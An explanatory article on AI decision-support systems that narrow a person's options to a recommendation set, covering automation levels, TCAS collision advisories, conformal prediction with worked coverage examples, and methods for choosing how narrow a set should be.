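# Designing AI decision-support systems that restrict their own recommendation sets

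## What a system that recommends a limited set of options does

An advisory system recommends options to a person, who makes the decision. Most familiar systems recommend a single option. A smaller group starts with every option open to the person, eliminates most of them, and recommends the few that remain, which form the recommendation set. Computer scientists have mostly studied these systems on classification problems, where the person has to find the one correct answer, and more recently on problems where the person takes a series of actions.

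Suppose someone has to choose which of sixteen labels describes a photograph. A classifier, a program that scores how well each label fits the image, narrows the list to, say, dog, bear and cat, and the person picks one of those. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, using lists that varied in length from image to image. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices over 1,200 photographs. Without help, people named 76.0% of the images correctly, while the classifier's first choice was right for 84.8%.

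A list of possible answers is called a prediction set. If it lists actions, such as tackling a particular burning patch of forest next, it is called an action set.

### Showing, blocking and acting

Now suppose the animal in the photograph is an elephant. What happens next depends on how the designer treats the thirteen missing labels.

A recommended set can be non-binding ("lenient" in the research papers) or binding ("strict"). Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built both versions. Their lenient version included an option marked "Other", which let participants pick a label outside the list. Their strict version offered only the listed labels, so a person who recognised an elephant would still get the answer wrong if the list omitted "elephant". *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the strict rule to actions.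 Its 1,600 participants fought a simulated wildfire on a grid of tiles, where some burning tiles appeared faded and players could not select them.

In a third design, called algorithmic triage, the machine handles some cases alone and a human handles the rest. The person's skill does not affect the cases the machine handles. It matters a great deal in the other two designs, because the system limits only what it proposes or what the person can select, and a careless user can still choose the wrong label from a good list.

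When a person must choose from the system's set and it contains only one option, the system has in effect made the decision. In the wildfire system, one adjustable number determines how close an action's score must be to the best score for the action to stay available. The setting can range from keeping every action to keeping only the top-ranked one, in which case the player merely carries out the AI agent's choice.

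In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. The wording usually quoted now comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 2 the computer offers all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 5 upward it also carries out the action, at level 5 only with the person's approval and at level 10 without regard to the person. A system that recommends a limited set of options is therefore at level 3.

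The ladder is a rough tool for this purpose. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system either was automated or was not, and they never intended the levels as design guidance. Level 3 does not distinguish between a list the person may go outside and one the person may not, and in the elephant case that distinction determines whether the answer is right or wrong. Shneiderman (2020) makes the related objection that a single scale implies more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman would separate the two and aim for high levels of both. This approach fits recommendation sets better, because how far the system narrows the list and whether the person can go outside it are separate design choices.

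### A second example, from the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a much older advisory system with much more at stake. Airlines and aviation authorities began looking for such a system after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The US Congress made TCAS compulsory for many passenger aircraft after another collision in 1986, over Cerritos, California. The equipment works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio units that can reply with the aircraft's altitude, and estimates how long it will be until each aircraft is at its closest.

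TCAS II, the version on airliners, issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory usually comes first, with a threshold of 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. The crew hears "Traffic, Traffic" and sees a yellow or amber symbol. If the danger grows, the symbol turns red and the crew gets a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Its threshold is 15 to 35 seconds.

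The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) advises pilots to respond to a traffic advisory by looking for the other aircraft. They should not manoeuvre on that alert alone, partly because the bearing on the display is too inaccurate. They should respond to a resolution advisory at once, because the system requires the change in vertical speed to begin within five seconds.

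On the instrument panel, a resolution advisory looks a lot like an action set. A red arc on the vertical-speed dial marks the speeds to avoid, and a green arc marks the speeds to fly. Some advisories, which the FAA calls preventive, require no change of speed and only prohibit certain vertical speeds.

A pilot can still fly into the red, though. The crew remains responsible for the flight, and the FAA allows them to depart from a resolution advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they have definitely sighted the other aircraft and can ensure separation. The set is therefore non-binding, but crews are strongly expected to follow it, since a resolution advisory takes precedence even over an air traffic controller's instruction. Some autopilots respond to resolution advisories automatically. The same advice then becomes an example of the third design, with the pilot monitoring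 the response and taking over if the autopilot does not follow the advisory.

When the pilot does the flying, the system's protection depends on the pilot's response. According to an older FAA booklet on TCAS II, adequate separation depends on the pilot responding as the software's logic expects, which pilots do not always do. The booklet also describes safety studies which estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but would cause some of its own.

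### Terms for what the system and its user do

Compliance means following an alert or recommendation, as when a pilot climbs in response to a climb advisory. The meaning of reliance varies by field. In alarm research, it means taking no action because the system is silent. A crew that stops looking out of the window because the traffic display is empty relies on TCAS in this sense. This is unwise because TCAS II cannot track an aircraft without a working transponder. In research on AI advice, reliance means any use of the advice. In that literature, over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

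An override is a user's decision to act against a recommendation or dismiss an alert. The term does not imply that the decision was right or wrong. A designer would want users to override a wrong recommendation.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct option. At 95% coverage, one list in twenty omits it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that such figures are commonly misread as guarantees about the particular list on the screen. The 95% is an average over many cases, and coverage may be well above it for some kinds of case and well below it for others.

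A set also doesn't show which of its options are more likely. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a telehealth doctor who judges a skin condition from a photograph. Knowing that a rare but deadly disease has a moderate probability may be enough reason for the doctor to send the patient straight to a specialist. If the set lists the disease without a probability, the doctor has to work out how seriously to take it.

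Complementarity, a demanding standard, means that a person with the system does better than either the person or the system alone. In the image experiment, people who improved from 76.0% to 83% would have gained a lot from the system but still done worse than the classifier alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) lists shaping people's choice sets as one of several structures for joint decisions, along with triage and programs that learn when to defer to a human. The wildfire players did reach complementarity, because with the system they outscored not only unaided players, by about 30%, but also the AI agent, by a little over 2%.

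### Why shorter is not always better

With a binding set, the person is right only if the list contains the correct option and the person then picks it. The arithmetic is simple:

accuracy = coverage × the share of covered cases in which the person picks correctly

A shorter list makes picking easier and so raises the second factor. It also omits the right option more often, which lowers the first.

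In the image experiment, a list of all sixteen labels has 100% coverage but gives people no help, so their accuracy stays at 76.0%. If the list contains only the classifier's top choice, people have nothing to decide, and their accuracy equals the classifier's 84.8%. Any improvement on both has to come from lists of intermediate length. At 95% coverage, people would have to choose correctly in more than 89% of the cases where the right label is on the list to beat the classifier. At 80% coverage they could not beat it, because even a perfect chooser would be right only 80% of the time.

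People seem to choose better from shorter lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped their photographs by difficulty and found that accuracy was higher with smaller sets, except on very easy images. Without this gain, cutting the list from sixteen labels to three would only add errors, because it would sometimes remove the correct label.

Designers can use conformal prediction to choose a system's coverage, which is how often its sets include the correct answer. The method builds these sets using past cases with known answers. Higher coverage requires longer sets. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) concludes that, once coverage is fixed, a system should be judged by how short its sets are. A better classifier produces shorter sets at the same coverage, which reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

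The formula does not hold for a non-binding set, where the person can choose an option outside it. They can then find the right answer when the set omits it, but they can also go wrong by choosing outside a set that contains it. Which happens more often depends on how well they can tell whether the set contains the right answer.

### The trouble with single recommendations

Each time a system gives a single recommendation, the user has to work out the answer and also decide whether that recommendation is wrong. Designers turned to sets of options largely because people often cannot judge the advice reliably.

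People who struggle to tell good advice from bad can do worse than if they had accepted all of it, as a recent experiment shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. Most of those overrides were mistakes, since participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They rejected about 28% of the good advice and 39% of the bad, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. They responded appropriately in roughly 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted everything.

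Richer interfaces did not fix this. Between two of the experiment's conditions, the rate at which people accepted correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the rate at which they successfully rejected incorrect advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had become more willing to follow the AI without getting better at spotting its errors.

The problem is worse in some situations than in others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help and found that they handled the advice well. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the teams in more than 10% of such cases. People naturally trust an answer more when several AIs agree on it, which makes a shared mistake harder to recognize.

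In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed binding sets, lists from which the person must choose, so that the person doesn't have to judge when to trust the system. The designer settles that in advance by choosing how often the list may omit the right answer, and the person considers only the options that remain. They also considered this natural, because experts facing many alternatives tend to narrow them to a few before deciding.

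The first tests were simulations, some of them with real expert predictions. The later experiment with 2,751 people supported the idea to the extent that participants did better with binding lists than with non-binding ones. However, the task was labelling images, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. In medicine or aviation, a binding list that omits the right option forces an error, even though the expert may know the right answer. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, an expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

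## Building a recommendation set with a known error rate

Anyone who imposes a binding list needs to know how often it will omit the right answer. The classifier's own probabilities are not enough to tell, because a neural network can give its top-ranked labels an average probability of 90% and still be wrong far more than 10% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, checks those probabilities against past cases. The version in common use, split conformal prediction, takes only a few lines of code.

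### From scores to a set

The designer trains the classifier on one part of the data and keeps another part, the calibration set, out of training. This separation matters because a classifier usually looks better on examples it has learned from than on new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the rest of the recipe. For m calibration cases it goes like this:

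1. Choose α, the share of cases in which the set may omit the right answer.
2. Run the classifier on each calibration case and find the probability it gives to the true label. The case's score is 1 minus that probability, so a score near 1 means the classifier gave the right answer almost no chance.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
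4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way, as 1 minus its probability. The set consists of all labels that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.90, and the designer picks α = 0.2. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.62. A label therefore needs a probability of at least 0.38 to get onto the list. Three new cases, each with possible labels A, B and C, come out very differently:

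| Probabilities of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 | A and B |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.93, 0.97 | A |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.67, 0.69 | empty |

With nine calibration cases and α = 0.05, the threshold's position would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10. There is no tenth score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and lists every label. A designer who wants 95% coverage without always listing every label needs at least 19 calibration cases.

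### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

Hullman and colleagues explain the argument in terms of ranks. Take the new case's score for its true label and put it with the nine old scores. Nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, so its score is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the largest, or anything in between. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. Whenever it is, it is no higher than the eighth-smallest old score, so the true label is in the set. Coverage is therefore 80%. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case, and if no two scores tie, the general result is

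1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m+1)

The argument does not depend on how accurate the classifier is. If its scores were random noise, the sets would still reach 80% coverage, but they would have to include a large random selection of labels.

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score above gives the shortest lists on average, but the lists tend to include the true label too rarely for hard groups of cases and too often for easy ones. Designers can instead use adaptive prediction sets, whose score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. The version Angelopoulos and Bates give always lists at least one label.

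### What to do with an empty set

An empty set is always wrong, since one of the labels must be correct. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) interprets an empty set to mean that no prediction can be made at the chosen confidence level. In that paper's breast cancer test, which had two possible labels, almost 19% of the sets were empty and none contained both labels.

An empty set can't contain the right answer, so it counts toward the allowed error rate. If 5% of sets are empty at 80% coverage, the other sets contain the right answer in 80 out of 95 cases, or about 84%. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives an extreme example in which the allowed error rate α is 0.2 and a fifth of the sets are empty, so most of the remaining predictions should be correct.

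Sometimes a set is empty because the case is unlike the data used to build the model. *Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods* (2020), a commentary on drug-discovery software, supports this explanation for chemical compounds. A set can also be empty because the classifier gives several labels similar probabilities, as in the third row of the table.

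In either situation, a sensible system would show the full list with a notice that it could not narrow the options. Adding labels never removes the right one, so the coverage guarantee still holds. Showing only the top label would also preserve the guarantee, but it is a poor choice for a binding system. In the third row, it would force the person to accept a label with a 36% probability.

### What the guarantee does not promise

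The 80% in the example is marginal coverage, an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. Conditional coverage would mean at least 80% for every kind of case. The example lacks it because some cases get an empty set, which can't contain the right answer.

Even specialists blur the distinction between average coverage and coverage for an individual case. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a patient whose set is {B, D} at 95% confidence, and states that the patient has one of those diseases with 95% probability. The method does not establish this, since the patient may belong to a poorly covered group. Hullman and colleagues also cite applied papers that describe such sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible input.

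Angelopoulos and Bates show that a system can achieve its promised average coverage while failing an entire group. For example, if 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B still have 90% coverage.

If the designer knows which groups matter, the remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each one. The same approach works for classes, such as "cancer" and "normal" in a medical classifier, but the system doesn't know a new patient's true class, so it has to check each candidate label against that label's own threshold. Both methods take more data, because every group or class needs enough calibration cases of its own.

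The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases come from a different population. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a disease classifier for MRI scans whose calibration set is half infants and half adults. Only 5% of the patients it is used on are infants. If the relation between scans and diseases stays the same, the designer can correct for this by weighting the calibration scores. Each infant's score would get a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and each adult's a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9.

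Gradual drift is harder because nobody knows its size in advance. Designers can give older cases less weight, for example by reducing each case's weight by 1% whenever a new one arrives. The threshold then follows recent conditions, but it is based on the equivalent of only about 200 equally weighted cases, however long the record is. The designer still has to check coverage once the system is in use.

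### How many calibration cases are enough

Even when the population stays the same, a hospital that installs a system gets the coverage that goes with one particular calibration set. A lucky draw gives more than the target and an unlucky one gives less. Vovk worked out the distribution. If no scores tie, coverage for a fixed calibration set follows

Beta(m + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(m+1)α⌋

and these brackets mean rounding down. In the example l = 2, so the distribution is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 80%, but it is very wide. There is about a 20% chance that the system's true coverage is below 70%, and a 7% chance that it is below 60%.

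Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many cases and α = 0.1, coverage has about a 96% probability of falling between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). This range narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

The difference between average coverage and coverage for one calibration set also affects how designers can choose α. The average guarantee requires them to fix α without looking at the calibration scores. Straitouri and colleagues wanted to use those scores to find the α that would help experts most, so for their binding system they worked with coverage for a fixed calibration set instead.

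Collecting a thousand cases is often impractical. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting stress-related failure in aircraft design. The data are expensive, and engineers want an error estimate for each region of the aircraft, some of which have very few samples. The paper argues that a guarantee about average coverage is not very informative with so little data, and proposes a guarantee about the coverage of the single predictor that the engineers will actually use.

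The nine-score example shows how extra assurance makes the sets larger. With the threshold at 0.62, there is a 44% chance that true coverage is below 80%. Raising the threshold to the largest score, 0.90, cuts this chance to 13%. But a label then needs a probability of only 0.10 to be included, so the sets in the first and third rows of the table grow to include all three labels.

### Rare classes

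Separate thresholds for each class work badly when some classes are very rare. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that a class with fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration examples gets an infinite threshold. Such a class appears in every set. At 90% coverage, a class needs at least nine examples to avoid this. Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, has a median of three held-out examples per species, according to *Predicted Class Correction* (2026). At least half the species would therefore appear in every set.

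In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) compared two ways of setting thresholds for a 90% target. With one shared threshold, the lists averaged only 1.57 species, but 421 of the 1,081 species were left off the list more than half the time when they were the right answer. With a separate threshold for each species, no species was left off that often, but the average list had 780 species, too many for an amateur botanist to read.

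Their first solution changes the score to the classifier's probability for a species divided by that species' share of the training data. Suppose a common plant makes up 5% of the photographs and gets a probability of 0.50, while a rare one makes up 0.01% and gets 0.02. The ratios are 10 and 200, so the rare plant now ranks first. Using the same threshold on this ratio for every species keeps the 90% marginal guarantee. The average list grew only to 2.57 species, and the number of species with coverage below 50% fell from 421 to 180.

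The ratio comes from a different objective, macro-coverage, which averages coverage over classes with equal weight. Marginal coverage weights each class by how often it occurs, so common plants dominate it. The designer can also give chosen classes extra weight. When Ding and colleagues did this for the 33 species at risk in the wild, coverage of those species improved, the lists grew slightly, and the other species showed no discernible loss.

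A second solution takes a weighted average of the two kinds of threshold. Putting 99% of the weight on each species' own threshold and 1% on the shared one reduced the average list from 780 species to 7.6. The list shrinks this much because the classifier gives most rare species probabilities close to zero. A threshold of exactly 1 includes all of these species, but lowering it slightly excludes most of them. The guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, here from 90% to 80%, although coverage in the tests stayed close to 90%.

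The value of longer lists depends on who reads them. Ding and colleagues simulated mixtures of experts, who always recognise the right species if it is listed, and guessers, who pick from the list at random. Separate thresholds did well only when the users were mostly experts. The shorter lists performed well with every mixture, and adjusting for rarity improved the results for the worst-served species. Real users probably fall somewhere between the two simulated types.

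The rarity-adjusted score aims for high macro-coverage without guaranteeing any particular level. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) provides such a guarantee by weighting the calibration cases according to their labels. A class can still have low coverage if higher coverage in other classes makes up the difference.

*Predicted Class Correction* uses the classifier's internal parameters to set a separate threshold for each class that has no calibration examples. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it raised coverage of the worst-covered of these classes by 5.8 percentage points with lists of the same average length. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.6 to 11 points, so the gain could be very small. Six of the eight methods it was compared with did not change this coverage.

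### Answers from a language model

A classifier scores every label on a fixed list, so the right one is always a candidate. A language model that writes free-form answers has no such list, so the usual workaround is to ask it the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, score the groups and keep those that pass a threshold. If the model never writes the right answer, the set can't include it, whatever the threshold. Some earlier methods assumed that the sampled answers would always include the right one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic.

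In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the resulting minimum error rate from calibration questions. They divide the number of questions with no acceptable sampled answer by the number of calibration questions plus one. If 300 of 999 questions have none, the minimum is about 30%, so the system cannot guarantee 90% coverage. They tested five models on six sets of questions, with 20 sampled answers per question. Coverage typically missed the target when the permitted error rate, α, was below this minimum and met it when α was above. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but by less each time.

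The lowest achievable error rate can be very high. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from three small models on six question sets, aiming for 90% coverage. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set reached it. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B produced the right answer at least once for 36.7% of test questions, and coverage was also 36.7%.

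The lists in that test contained only 1.77 distinct answers on average, often because the model repeated the same wrong answer. A short list from a classifier usually indicates an easy case, but a user who took a short list here as a sign of confidence would have been badly misled.

A larger model helped only a little. Across all questions, the share with a right answer among the samples rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many parameters. On SimpleQA, the larger model reached only 36.6%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably do better, but any model that has to generate its own candidates is still limited by how often they include a right answer.

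Designers can separate errors where the model never generated an acceptable answer from those where the threshold removed one, as *MiRD* (2026) does. More sampling may help with the first kind, and a looser threshold with the second. Azizi also trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear among the samples. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions that passed this filter, compared with 65% overall, but that is still well short of 90%.

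Another option is to let the set include an entry meaning "an answer not generated". *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) counts a set as valid if it contains either the right answer or this entry. This makes coverage targets reachable, but a system could meet any target by adding the entry every time. Azizi's detector added the entry to 45.9% of questions and reached 92.4% coverage when sets with the entry counted as valid. When it added the entry, the right answer was missing only 57% of the time. Two competing rules added the entry to more than 80% of questions. Azizi therefore recommends reporting ordinary coverage, coverage with the extra entry, and how often the entry appears.

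## Choosing how narrow the set should be

Conformal prediction lets a designer limit how often a set omits the right answer, but it does not determine what that limit should be. When users must choose from the set, the best limit depends on the user as well as on the classifier.

### Deriving the accuracy formula

Write Y for the right answer, C for the set and Ŷ for the person's choice. The chance of a correct choice splits into two parts:

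P(Ŷ = Y) = P(Y in C) × P(Ŷ = Y | Y in C) + P(Y not in C) × P(Ŷ = Y | Y not in C)

The last probability is zero for a binding set, which leaves the formula given earlier: coverage times the user's success rate when the right option is present. Three invented settings show how the two factors pull against each other:

| Setting | Coverage | Success when the right option is present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
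| Wide | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Narrow | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Going from wide to medium lowers coverage by four points but raises success by ten. Going from medium to narrow cannot improve success further. Even a person who always picked the correct answer when the narrow set included it would be right only 85% of the time, just under the 85.5% success rate at the medium setting.

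The success rate can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the designer narrows the medium sets so that they omit the right answer in ten more cases out of every hundred, and that people had been getting five of those ten right. People choose no better in the other 85 cases. The success rate still climbs from 90% to about 95%, because it now excludes those ten harder cases, but accuracy falls from 85.5% to 80.5%. Designers should therefore compare accuracy, not the success rate alone.

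### The two extremes

A designer can always list every option, which leaves the decision to the person, or only the classifier's first choice, which leaves it to the classifier. If the designer can find the best width, decisions will therefore be at least as accurate as those made by the better of the two working alone.

Sometimes the best set has only one option. Suppose the classifier gives three labels accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A user who picks at random from the list is right 50% of the time if it contains only the top label, 40% if it contains the top two and 33% if it contains all three. A longer list also can't help any other user whose choice adds no information to the classifier's, because that user's accuracy is a weighted average of the listed labels' probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them.

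Showing only the top label may be best even for a user who knows a little, if the classifier is far better. If the top label has a probability of 0.97 and the next 0.02, listing both can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accuracy falls overall if the user wrongly rejects the top label even 3% of the time. By contrast, the simulated experts of Ding and colleagues always recognise the right answer when they see it, so they gain nothing from a shorter list and should get the full one.

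Straitouri and colleagues simulated the cases in between, with ten labels and the width that their method chose. The table shows the accuracy of the person using the system:

| Person alone | Classifier at 30% | Classifier at 50% | Classifier at 70% | Classifier at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

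The person and the classifier gain most from each other when they are about equally accurate. When one is 90% accurate and the other 30%, the better one gains at most one percentage point. More accurate users did best with longer sets. Having more possible labels also helped. With 100 labels, a person and a classifier that were each 50% accurate reached 83% together.

These figures are probably optimistic. The simulated people's mistakes depended on the true label but not on the particular case, whereas a real person and a real classifier may both struggle with the same blurry photograph.

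### Estimating success from past answers

The method behind that table needs a record of how people answer without help. From this the designer builds a confusion matrix, which gives, for each true label, the share of people who choose each possible answer. A discrete choice model, a standard tool for predicting which of several options people pick, then estimates what they would do with a shorter list. In the version used here, the multinomial logit model, the calculation for a given true label is

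success = chance of giving the right label unaided ÷ total chance of giving any label in the set

Suppose people shown cats answer "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 25%, "bear" 10% and something else 5%. The model predicts that they will pick correctly 0.60/0.85 = 71% of the time from a list of cat and dog, and 0.60/0.70 = 86% of the time from a list of cat and bear. Both lists have two labels, so the difficulty of the choice depends on which labels are listed as well as how many.

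With m calibration cases there are only m possible thresholds, so the computer can try them all. For each threshold, it builds sets for a separate collection of cases with known answers and averages the predicted success over those cases, counting zero wherever the set omits the right answer. It then chooses the threshold with the highest average.

If this second collection also has m cases, then with probability 1 − δ all m averages are within √(ln(m/δ)/2m) of their true values. For 1,200 cases and δ = 0.1, that is 6.3 percentage points, so the chosen width could be about 12.5 points worse than the best. This is a loose worst-case bound, and in the simulations the chosen width came very close to the best. Cutting the data from 1,200 cases to 160 hardly reduced the benefit.

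The bound covers only sampling error. It assumes that the choice model is correct, and the model assumes that people's relative preference for "cat" over "dog" stays the same whatever else is on the list. Psychologists have documented many exceptions, so Straitouri and colleagues also simulated people who benefit from a shorter list only if it contains a single label. These simulated people still did better with the system when the classifier was accurate, because many of the sets contained only the right label.

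On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes with real people's answers, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and three classifiers were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. No one used the system in this test, but the model predicted that people using its sets would be right 98.7% to 99.0% of the time. The best fixed-length lists reached only 96.7% to 98.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the length vary with the case.

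The confusion matrix also becomes harder to estimate as the number of labels grows. With sixteen labels it has 256 entries, which a designer can estimate from a few thousand answers, but with the 1,081 plant species in Pl@ntNet-300K it would have more than a million.

### Learning the width from live use

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let the system learn from users' actual answers instead of using the choice model. They treated the problem as a multi-armed bandit, which is like finding the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each width is one machine. The system tries a width on a case, finds out whether the person was right, and gradually discards the widths that do badly. Its regret is the expected number of correct answers lost compared with using the best width from the start.

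An ordinary bandit algorithm learns about one width per case, but one that assumes counterfactual monotonicity can learn about several at once. Under this assumption, if two nested sets for the same case both contain the right answer, a person who would pick it from the larger set would also pick it from the smaller one. It follows that a person who fails with the smaller set would also fail with the larger. Conformal sets for one case are always nested, so the assumption applies to any two widths whose sets contain the right answer.

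One example round has seven widths and starts with a photograph of a bear. The algorithm begins with the middle width, and the person correctly picks "bear".

| Width | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | wrong, since "bear" is missing |
| 2 | dog, cat | wrong, since "bear" is missing |
| 3 | dog, cat, bear | right, by the assumption |
| 4 | dog, cat, bear, elephant | right, as observed |
| 5 to 7 | longer lists | unknown |

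The algorithm tests width 6, the middle of the three that remain, on the next photograph. Suppose the person gets it wrong although the right label is on the list. The algorithm then counts a failure for width 7 too, and tests width 5 on the third photograph. Three photographs have now produced at least one result for each of the seven widths, while an ordinary algorithm would have needed seven photographs. The algorithm then calculates a confidence interval for each width's accuracy, drops any width whose interval lies entirely below another's, and starts the next round.

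For m widths and a planned total of T cases, where T is at least √m, the expected regret after t cases is at most

O(√(t · log m · log T)), compared with O(√(m · t · log T)) for ordinary algorithms

where O means "up to a constant factor". The improvement is that m has become log m. With 120 widths, the number of calibration images in their experiment, log m is about 7 in base 2. If the constants were equal, the bound would be about four times smaller.

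In a replay of answers from a study of 2,751 people, the algorithms that used the assumption had clearly lower regret than those that did not. The algorithms that used it also found more accurate widths than the choice-model method.

No experiment can confirm counterfactual monotonicity directly, because nobody can see the same photograph for the first time with two different lists. The assumption could plausibly fail sometimes. For example, seeing "wolf" next to "dog" might prompt someone to look harder at the ears, so the longer list would help. A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires only that people on average do at least as well with the smaller set. Researchers can test that by giving different people different lists, and the study's data broadly supported it. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez altered the data to violate the stronger assumption more and more often,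 the algorithms got worse gradually.

Feedback is the harder problem in practice, because the algorithm needs the right answer after every case, and in medicine that may take months or never arrive. The algorithm also has to try poor widths on real cases to rule them out, so in a clinic some of the regret would be wrong diagnoses. It seems safer to run it on old cases with known answers and then use a fixed width.

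### Sets that skip a likely label

The choice-model method and the bandit search among conformal sets, which add labels in order of the classifier's score. De Toni, Okati and colleagues showed in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) that the best set may not be a conformal set.

Their example has three labels with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When label 1 is right, the person picks at random. When label 2 or 3 is right, the person picks it 60% of the time and label 1 the other 40%, so they never confuse 2 with 3.

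| Set | Accuracy | Can a conformal method produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | yes |
| 1, 2 | 0.41 | yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.49 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 0.60 | no |

The best set leaves out the most likely label. This guarantees an error in 40% of cases, but the person always chooses correctly in the other 60%.

De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can solve every instance in a reasonable time as the number of labels grows. Their proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. They treat each point as a label, make all labels equally likely, and assume that the person never confuses two labels whose points are linked. A set of k mutually linked labels then gives an accuracy of k divided by the total number of labels. A fast method for finding the most accurate set would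 therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an approximation factor smaller than the number of labels, L. These results concern the worst case for large L. With sixteen labels, a computer can try all 65,536 possible sets, but with fifty there are about a million billion.

For larger problems they proposed a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the estimated accuracy. It uses the classifier's probabilities and the same choice model as before. The search runs once with only the top label available, once with the top two, and so on up to all L labels. Each run continues until it has added every available label, and the method keeps the best set found at any step across all runs. The number of steps grows as L⁴, which is 6.25 million for fifty labels, ignoring constant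 factors.

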